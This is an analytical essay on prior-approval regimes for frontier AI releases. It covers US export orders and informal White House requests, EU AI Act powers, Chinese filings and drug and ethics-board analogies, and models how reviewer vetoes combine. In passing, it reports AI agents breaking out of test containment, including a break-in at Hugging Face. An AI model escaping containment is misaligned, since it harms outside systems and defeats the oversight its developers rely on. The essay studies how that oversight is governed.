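While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identified them as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

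OpenAI began a preview with around 20 companies on 26 June, but it is unclear whether officials chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved their participation, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Approval would mean the government could veto individual customers, while "shared" could mean only that OpenAI notified it.

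Sam Altman called the request bad news and said OpenAI had intended an open launch that day. On 8 July, 12 days into the restriction, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

No published legal order required OpenAI to comply with the government's request. The executive order's framework was not yet finished, and the request did not follow the order's sequence, in which the government tests a model before other partners get access. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

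### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may share a model with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

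Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays what three people connected to the executive order told Axios. Officials would review closed models in secure environments, and for 30 days the developer's employees would face limits on using them. Open-source models would be exempt, even though nobody can recall them after release. If this account is accurate, the review can delay some internal use of closed models.

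The exemption could spare smaller developers the delay, but they may also have had less chance to influence the rules. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview given to companies, and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication in September (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September relies on the companies' own controls and on outside auditors, and gives officials no formal say over individual releases. It did not replace the framework or limit the government's use of export controls. Bills to regulate frontier models were pending in Congress in the second half of the year.

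### Why a company might obey a request

A voluntary review can work as a veto if a developer expects worse treatment after refusing, even if officials never mention export controls. Suppose waiting two weeks would cost a company $20 million, and an order shutting down its model would cost $200 million. If refusing raises the chance of such an order by more than ten percentage points, the company can expect to save money by waiting.

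Doubts about the order's legality may not help the company much. A court could eventually strike it down, but most of the $200 million might be gone by then. Legion went to court 11 days after the directive, and the controls ended before any known ruling.

The three episodes provide different amounts of evidence for this explanation.

| Episode | What the government did | Did it change the release? | Why did the company comply? |
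|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Refused to let Anthropic widen access | Probably, since Anthropic wanted to admit more users | Unknown; export controls had not yet been used this way |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Required a licence for foreign access | Yes, both models went offline | It had received a legal order |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June–8 July | Asked for a limited preview | Yes, by Altman's account | Fear of a similar order is plausible but inferred |

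The Mythos Preview episode came before the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear of a repeat cannot explain it. Anthropic had other reasons to avoid a dispute with the government. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. By late April it was also working with officials on the approach that became the June order. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for general access, so it may have accepted the government's caution more readily than it would have for an ordinary product.

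The Fable 5 case is the best evidence that a refusal can lead to an export order. If Sacks is right, the government asked first and used its legal power only after Anthropic refused. But Anthropic's statement describes only verbal evidence of a possible flaw and a letter without specifics. Tech Policy Press warned soon afterwards that nearly everything in the public record was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with something at stake.

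Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so it was not punished for refusing the voluntary review. Britain and the United States had both reviewed the model, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. Anthropic reportedly refused a later request to repair or withdraw it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that taking part in a review does not protect them from a shutdown, which makes a review less attractive but a direct request from the White House harder to ignore.

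There is strong evidence that the government changed the launch of GPT-5.6, but only circumstantial evidence of OpenAI's motive. The Center for American Progress thinks the company certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing fits, and OpenAI must have known about the shutdown, but it explained the short preview as the strongest path to wider availability. It may also have shared some of the security concerns or wanted good relations with a government that buys its services. A private memo weighing the risk of an export order would be stronger evidence of its motive than the timing.

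On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presented the two June episodes as confirmation of its earlier warning that the order had created an involuntary approval regime. This somewhat overstates the case, because Commerce relied on powers that existed before the order and could have sent its letter even if Trump had never signed the order. The episodes support the weaker claim that the government could stop a major release whether or not it had a voluntary review.

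The threat has limits. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban on a leading American model could damage confidence in the whole industry, so a developer might doubt that officials would impose one over a minor disagreement. Export law also concerns access by foreigners, and the Fable 5 order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. According to Mondaq's account, the company has since updated its privacy policy so it can collect nationality data. A developer that could check nationality quickly might respond to the next order by cutting off only foreign users, which would still be expensive but would let it keep serving American users.

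### The case for acting quickly and in secret

The administration says it can improve security without regulating the industry heavily. In the order, Trump promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and to have the best and most secure technology deployed rapidly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the measures as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

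Speed is the strongest argument for informal powers. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, whereas a new regulation normally requires public notice and a comment period. If a model could help attackers shut down a power grid, a rule that took months would come too late. A request can be even faster, and it lets a company and its reviewers negotiate a limited release instead of choosing between a full launch and none.

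A staged release also gives banks, hospitals and software companies time to use a model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get it. The Business Software Alliance, which represents major software and AI developers, welcomed the order's voluntary and phased approach for this reason, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

Some secrecy is also reasonable, because published test questions could show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to pass. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant who criticises the framework, accepts that models able to find software flaws can be used for both defence and attack, and that governments have long reviewed such dual-use technology before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the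 action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### Criteria, appeals and favouritism

De Mooy objects less to the review than to the lack of rules for it. She argues that developers should be able to predict before training ends whether a model will be covered. She points out that the government has long published the limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly name the hacking abilities that trigger a review without revealing the tests.

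Without published criteria, a developer also can't tell what would satisfy the government. Anthropic argued that recalling models for flaws as narrow as the one in Fable 5 would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no company can make safeguards that are impossible to get round. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create it with a process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for bypassing the voluntary scheme it had announced ten days earlier and using the fastest and least accountable tool available.

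Informal requests are harder to challenge than formal orders. Legion could ask a judge to vacate the Commerce directive, but a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in late June would have struggled to find anything to challenge, because OpenAI had agreed to the delay. OpenAI could have refused, but the request was effective because refusing meant risking whatever officials did next.

Critics also fear that officials will reward friends and punish enemies, and Anthropic's history with the administration gives them some grounds. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, halted the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, according to Raw Story's *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the Fable 5 order. Rozenshtein also cited reports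 that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation. The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to want its product banned. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, so Anthropic was not the only target. But they treated the companies unequally: OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic faced a worldwide shutdown after its own. If the government published its reasons for each decision, outsiders could better judge whether the difference came from the models or from the companies' relations with the White House.

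The choice of early users also leaves room for favouritism. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had approved access, with no published criteria for joining them. A bank on the list could repair its systems weeks before a competitor that was left off. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access before an election and denies it to the other party's. The order has no rule against this, though nobody has shown that it has happened.

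De Mooy would fix the missing deadline by letting the developer release its model when the review period expires. An official who wanted more time would have to cite a legal power and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. The government would therefore have to act to prolong a delay, as the executive order seems to intend. But this would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the testers didn't finish in time. To avoid that, they would need enough staff to finish in 30 days or a statute that allowed them to extend the review.

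## Approval regimes in law and in proposals

An approval law could settle what the US government left open in 2026: who decides, by what criteria and deadline, and whether a model may launch if officials don't respond. Most of the laws that now cover frontier models let a developer release a model without prior approval and answer questions afterward.

Legal regimes differ most in what they allow a reviewer to do. Some forbid a release until the reviewer approves it. Others let the reviewer order a product off the market, prompt another body to investigate, or only make information public. The table includes two older American regimes, for drugs and for research on people, because reviewers have been refusing approval under them for decades.

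| Regime | What the reviewer can do | What happens if the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public AI services | Approve or refuse a service before launch | The service stays closed to the public |
| US drug approval | Approve or refuse a drug before sale | The drug stays off the market |
| US research ethics boards | Approve a study, require changes or refuse it | The study cannot start |
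| European Commission, under the AI Act | Demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer | The model stays on sale |
| EU scientific panel | Send an alert that the Commission must consider | The panel prompts no inquiry |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Collect and check what developers disclose | The release goes ahead |

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

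The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore receive the notice before launch, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

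In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The implementing regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2025), requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, so 31 experts must agree, however many attend.

The alert puts a model on the agenda of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, but cannot block its release. The Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers, and it can decide not to, because Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" act. The Act's Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, which sounds automatic, but a recital cannot override an article.

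Twenty experts, a third of the panel, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a developer they think has broken the rules, but none of these parties can delay a launch.

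Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or after an alert. This can include access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still expect evidence for such a drastic step.

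A developer that ignores a request under the EU AI Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

A fine does not take a model offline. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would risk at most €1.5 billion by ignoring a withdrawal request. If staying on the European market were worth €2 billion, the developer could gain by paying the fine, unless it expected further fines. The threat is probably enough to make most developers comply, since few would want an open conflict with the regulator of such a large market.

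Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case. The developer therefore proposes and the Commission accepts or refuses, as in the setter model. But the Commission is in a stronger position than a reviewer with only a veto, because it can demand measures of its own if it dislikes the offer. The model normally stays on sale during the dialogue, which helps the developer.

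### What Brussels has done with its powers

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release.

The AI Office then turned to the July break-in at Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's models during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily but the office judged the documents insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner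 responsible for technology, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the scientific panel helped write the questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model broke out of containment and explain what they had changed since. The panel thus influenced the inquiry without sending a qualified alert, and there is no public sign that it has ever sent one.

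Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. No evaluation, demand for withdrawal or fine is publicly known.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, so some lawyers think the Commission has no case. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk properly. This argument seems stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing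 to the public in the same week as the break-in, than for the unreleased model that took part in it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a product but can do little about internal deployment.

Christoph had warned in May that the AI Office was short of staff and independent evaluators. He thought its best guide was the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X, formerly Twitter, in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings, and a frontier model may well be obsolete in that time.

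### Permission before launch in China and India

China comes closest to prior approval of AI models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator has made a completed filing a condition of public launch for chatbots, whereas under China's older rules for recommendation algorithms a company files only after its service has started.

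The developer tests its model against a technical standard and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which checks them and tries out the model. The national office then makes the final decision. The 2024 version of the standard required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer, so a developer couldn't pass by making it refuse everything.

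The Measures give officials no deadline for deciding on a filing, and the process often takes months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August. An employee of another company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed at first for reasons that were not very clear, so staff consulted other companies and guessed at what to change. Officials do not seem to refuse most applicants permanently, since 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

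The Measures exempt companies that use a model only internally. Other models can fail review if they miss the standard's pass marks or produce content that the Measures prohibit, such as incitement to overthrow the state. The standard's risks mainly concern politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. It had no separate category for helping someone build a biological weapon or for escaping human control. China's experience shows that officials can review hundreds of models before launch, but it provides little evidence about whether they can recognise a catastrophic risk.

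On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory saying companies should get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after criticism from entrepreneurs and investors, the ministry dropped the requirement and advised companies to label such models instead, according to Tu (2024), *India removes approval requirement for AI model launches*.

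The Indian government had said the first advisory was not legally binding but had also called it "the future of regulation". Like the White House's request over GPT-5.6, the advisory relied on companies' expectations of what officials might do later. The government backed down within two weeks, so the advisory probably had little time to change any launch.

### Disclosure laws in three American states

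California's SB 53 leaves the release decision with the developer. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

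Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The aim is to gather evidence for later laws, because legislating too early may entrench a bad policy, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

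In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor brought the final law much closer to California's. Even the stricter original bill would have let developers judge the risk first, with the attorney general able to sue afterwards.

None of these frameworks requires developers to get a reviewer's consent before releasing a model. A judge might still block a release in a lawsuit under other laws, such as the public nuisance law that Bonta used against OpenAI, but someone would first have to learn of the danger and persuade the court.

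### Drug approval and the burden of proof

Under a 1938 United States law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted. In 1960 the agency assigned its reviewer Frances Kelsey an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

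Kelsey used a power to delay as a veto, but this took unusual persistence. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug. It must supply evidence that the drug is safe and evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. De Mooy's proposal for frontier models resembles the pre-1962 rule, because it would let a developer release its model when the review period expires.

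The older default still applies to drug trials. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. The FDA's silence is therefore enough for a small, supervised trial, but not for sale to millions of people. An AI law could likewise allow limited access to a model unless the regulator objects, but require approval for general access.

The FDA also consults outside experts, but their power is only advisory. In November 2020, ten of the eleven members of one panel found that the main favourable trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June. The EU's scientific panel could likewise issue an alert that regulators decide not to act on.

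Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether this system would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments, and they doubt that copying the system unchanged would work. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed chemical, a model can keep being changed by its developer or connected to new tools, so it is hard to define what the regulator has approved. Several companies may share responsibility for the finished product, and it can harm people other than its user. A drug trial measures how often known kinds of harm occur, but nobody can yet list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model or estimate how likely each problem is.

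These difficulties are serious, but they count against some forms of approval more than others. A licence could cover a named version with named tools and lapse when either changes. That would resolve much of the problem of defining what is being approved, but it would require more reviews. The regulator would still need to know which tests to require. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments might learn this from other kinds of AI regulation and from better evaluation methods, which is also the argument for starting with disclosure laws like California's.

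### The research ethics board's one-way veto

U.S. federal rules on research with human subjects provide the clearest model for a safety reviewer inside an institution. An institutional review board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Under section 46.112, the university or hospital may reject a study that the board has approved, but it may not approve one that the board has not approved.

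At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can launch a model that the Safety Advisory Group has advised against. A company that copied the research rule would stop its chief executive from overruling the reviewers in this way, but managers could still cancel a launch for any reason. It wouldn't need to give the reviewers power over anything else.

Other provisions protect the board's judgement. The board must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and members with a conflict of interest may not take part in a review. To save time, one experienced member can approve some low-risk studies alone, but refusing a study requires the full process.

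The board is weaker in scope. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), points out that these boards consider harm to the people in a study, but not harm to third parties or harm from later uses of the findings. A board with the same limits would be of little use for a frontier model, which could harm people who have never heard of it.

The quality of review also varies. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, sent a made-up study of a surgical product to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. A board's power to veto studies doesn't protect people if the board doesn't look closely, and applicants who can choose their board have reason to seek out one that doesn't.

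### Proposals for a power to block AI

Sahoo and colleagues propose similar vetoes for AI research, though their main concern is military use and surveillance rather than the public launch of a chatbot. Researchers and affected communities could block the transfer or deployment of a system, but not research or publication. They could use the veto only under specified conditions, such as credible evidence that the system would be used to break international law. Groups rather than individuals would decide, developers could appeal, and those who refused would be protected from retaliation.

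The case for a binding veto rests partly on a small mathematical model. When n bodies share responsibility, the chance of effective enforcement in the model is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α measures how well they coordinate. With the paper's default values of six bodies and α = 0.95, that is about 13 per cent. Competition also limits each body's restraint to 15 per cent of the maximum. In the model, ethics review without a veto therefore prevents only about 2 per cent of harm (13 per cent of 15 per cent), even if every risk is fully documented.

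With a veto, the model assumes 100 per cent enforcement and whatever level of restraint the veto demands, so the improvement is built into its assumptions. A veto that managers can override, or that its holders hesitate to use, would score much lower. The paper's more persuasive argument is that, historically, regimes that control dangerous technology have usually relied on binding decisions at a particular step, such as the export of a device, rather than on general statements of principle.

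The proposal is also an imperfect fit for AI companies. Sahoo and colleagues would introduce vetoes through university licences, research grant conditions, conferences and the websites that host models. Apart from the hosting sites, few of these have much influence over a company that trains a model with its own money and sells access to it. A hosting site could refuse to publish dangerous weights, but the developer could publish them elsewhere.

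In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for technical tests and audits of frontier models, with power to block or reverse a release that falls short of safety standards. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, summarises the essay and objects that the proposal would concentrate authority in the companies that build the models. Wang argues that these companies don't know the circumstances in which a hospital or bank will use a model and don't bear all the consequences. He would let the developer's safeguards limit what a model can do but give the organisation using it the final say over important actions. Wang has an interest in this conclusion because he also promotes his own system for approving such actions.

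Wang's objection applies better to decisions about use than to decisions about release. A bank may know best whether an AI agent should make a payment, but it has no special knowledge of whether the same model could help a stranger design a virus. The power to block releases also doesn't have to belong to developers. Anthropic supports giving it to the government, which would then make the final decision on Anthropic's own releases. A power to reverse releases, however, would not work on models whose weights are already public.

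In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part and supplied what officials asked for could still deploy a model with alarming test results. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing, but the bill leaves the question of a veto to a later Congress.

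### Delay, capture, weak tests and releases elsewhere

Prior approval delays safe models along with dangerous ones. Whether the delay is justified depends on how quickly officials could withdraw a dangerous model after release. Suppose 90 out of 100 models are safe, and each would be on sale for a year if there were no review or withdrawal. A safe model provides one point of benefit a month, and an unsafe one does four points of harm a month. A three-month review that catches every unsafe model leaves nine months of benefit from each safe one, or 810 points in total. Without review, the safe models would provide 1,080 points, but the ten unsafe ones would together do 40 points of harm a month until they were withdrawn. Review therefore gives the better result only if withdrawal would take more than six and three-quarter months.

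If all 100 launch at once, the safe ones add 1,080 points and the unsafe ones subtract 40 for every month they stay available. Withdrawal is then better than prior approval only if officials act within about six and three quarter months. The AI Office was still asking questions about the July break-in more than four months later. With open weights, withdrawal achieves nothing, and the total falls to 600 points.

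Weak tests reduce the advantage of prior approval. If the review catches only half of the unsafe models and nobody withdraws the rest, the total drops from 810 to 630. Officials could then take more than eleven months to withdraw unsafe models and still do better without prior approval. For open weights, prior approval would remain slightly ahead, at 630 against 600. The case against licensing is therefore stronger when a developer keeps control of its model than when it publishes the weights, although governments have often been more lenient towards open models. The EU's rules, however, remove most exemptions for open models that pose systemic risk.

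Supporters reply that developers may not build better tests unless approval is required. Drug companies pay for large trials because they can't sell without them, and a developer that must prove its model safe has a similar reason to invest in evaluation. This works only if the regulator can tell a demanding test from one designed to make a model look safe.

Capture is a danger in any regime where the same few companies deal repeatedly with the same officials. Large developers can afford a lengthy review better than a start-up can, so a leading company that calls for licensing may also want protection from competitors. Officials may also favour particular companies, as critics suspected in the dispute over Fable 5. Sahoo and colleagues accept that their veto committees could be captured. Their remedies of fixed triggers, public records and appeals seem sensible, but whoever appoints the committee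 could still favour a company. Removing formal approval wouldn't remove the risk, since an official who makes private requests can favour a company more easily than one who must publish reasons.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model refused approval in one country may be available in another. The EU applies its rules to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and most large companies would rather meet a demanding standard than lose so many customers. But enforcing the rules against foreign companies carries political risks. Bloomberg reports that the planned EU cases could increase tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

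In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted such models kept off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Virkkunen has said the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. The Act may be enough to remove a dangerous model from the European market, but that would not stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack a European hospital.

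## When several parties each hold a veto

An international body like the one the 400 scientists want would need a rule for how many members must object to block a release. If every member has a veto, fewer dangerous models will be released, but one member's mistake can block a safe one.

### How reviewers' errors add up

Suppose five reviewers examine every model independently, and each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe models and misses 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If any one of them can block a release, a model is released only when all five approve it. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, for a safe model and 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, for an unsafe one. The reviewers therefore block 41 per cent of safe models.

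Now suppose that blocking a release takes three objections. There are ten ways to choose three reviewers out of five, so the chance that exactly three wrongly object to a safe model is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. The small chances of four or five wrong objections bring the total to about 0.9 per cent. An unsafe model gets through when at least three reviewers miss it. The chances of three, four and five misses are 5.12, 0.64 and 0.03 per cent, which add up to about 5.8 per cent.

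The last column of the table shows the total score for 100 models, half of them safe, if each safe release adds one point and each unsafe release subtracts four.

| Objections needed to block | Safe models stopped | Unsafe models released | Score for 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each reviewer has a veto) | 41% | 0.03% | 29 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 45 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 38 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% | −3 |
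| 5 (any reviewer can release) | 0.001% | 67% | −84 |

Requiring two objections works best with these scores. Giving each reviewer a veto is best only if an unsafe release is more than 51 times as bad as a safe one is good. That may well be true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it is unlikely for one whose main fault is writing insecure software.

The figure of 0.03 per cent depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. Suppose the reviewers all rely on the developer's tests, and those tests miss the danger in one unsafe model out of ten. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent of unsafe models overall, but half of those misses are now common to all reviewers. With five vetoes, the share of unsafe models released rises from 0.03 to 10 per cent. If blocking takes three objections, it rises from 5.8 to 11 per cent. Five vetoes then block only slightly more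 unsafe models than the three-objection rule, but they still block 41 per cent of safe ones if false alarms remain independent.

A sixth reviewer with a separate method would help more than one who reads the same results as the other five. If she also misses 20 per cent of unsafe models, but independently of the shared tests, her veto cuts the share of unsafe models released from 10 to 2 per cent and raises the share of safe models stopped from 41 to 47 per cent. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so all reviewers who relied on those monitors would have had the same blind spot, however many there were.

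Unanimous approval can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* notes that the usual theory of collective verdicts assumes independent judges, and examines what happens when someone may have captured them. A captured panel is hardest to tell from an honest one when everyone agrees. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. An AI company could adopt a milder rule and order a fresh test by an outsider whenever its reviewers approve a high-risk model without raising any doubts.

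### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

The bottom row of the table shows the case without shared control. Five developers have the same unsafe model, and each would hold it back 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all five hold it back is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so at least one developer releases it 67 per cent of the time.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on her own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because it takes only one person who is too optimistic. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse and proposes a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone.

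When any party can block a release alone, the opposite error can occur. The most pessimistic reviewer can keep a safe model from being released, even if all five reviewers have good intentions. The 41 per cent in the top row is the chance of this happening.

But a wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrongful release, because a developer can resubmit a refused model but nobody can recall published weights. If every refused model got one fresh, independent review, five vetoes would stop 17 per cent of safe models instead of 41 per cent, and would still release only 0.06 per cent of unsafe ones. The reviewers would need new evidence, though, since a second vote on the same results would probably repeat the first mistake.

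The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle of conformity and quotes a concession by those who proposed it that history does not clearly support it. People who acted without general consent have often done good. Another essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that not every agent who can act alone is subject to the curse. A careful developer would ask why nobody else had released the model. If the developer initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and its own test came back clean, but it then learned that four others had found the model unsafe, it should put the chance that the model is safe at about one in 900. The curse is therefore worst among developers who don't share results or who discount their rivals' caution.

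### Why a reviewer might approve against her own evidence

Giving everyone a veto can also change how people vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free. A juror with doubts may reason that if her vote matters, all the others have seen convincing evidence, and so vote to convict. The paper shows that unanimity can therefore make juries likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

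In a model release, unanimous approval corresponds to a conviction. Suppose the five reviewers can't discuss their results, half of all models are safe, and each reviewer wants to be 80 per cent sure a model is safe before it is released, which means odds of 4 to 1. One reviewer's test comes back bad. If the other four have approved the model because their tests were good, the odds that it is safe are still 51 to 1, so she should approve it too.

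But if all five always reasoned this way, their approvals would not depend on their test results. In the model's equilibrium, a reviewer with a bad result approves anyway about 24 per cent of the time. The five reviewers then release 0.9 per cent of unsafe models, nearly 30 times as many as when each votes on her own evidence, and still stop 33 per cent of safe ones. With ten reviewers, the share of unsafe models released rises to 1.4 per cent.

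A rule that requires two objections to block a release does better on both counts and gives reviewers no reason to vote against their own evidence. Under this rule, a reviewer's vote matters only when exactly one colleague has objected. If her own test result is also bad, the chance that the model is safe is only 59 per cent, so she objects.

This result may not hold under different assumptions. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. In the release example, if the reviewers share their results honestly and all want the same degree of certainty, they will approve a model with one bad result and refuse a model with two, so five vetoes produce the same decisions as the two-objection rule. Reviewers who want different degrees of certainty have less reason to be honest, since a cautious one might exaggerate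 a bad result to persuade the others.

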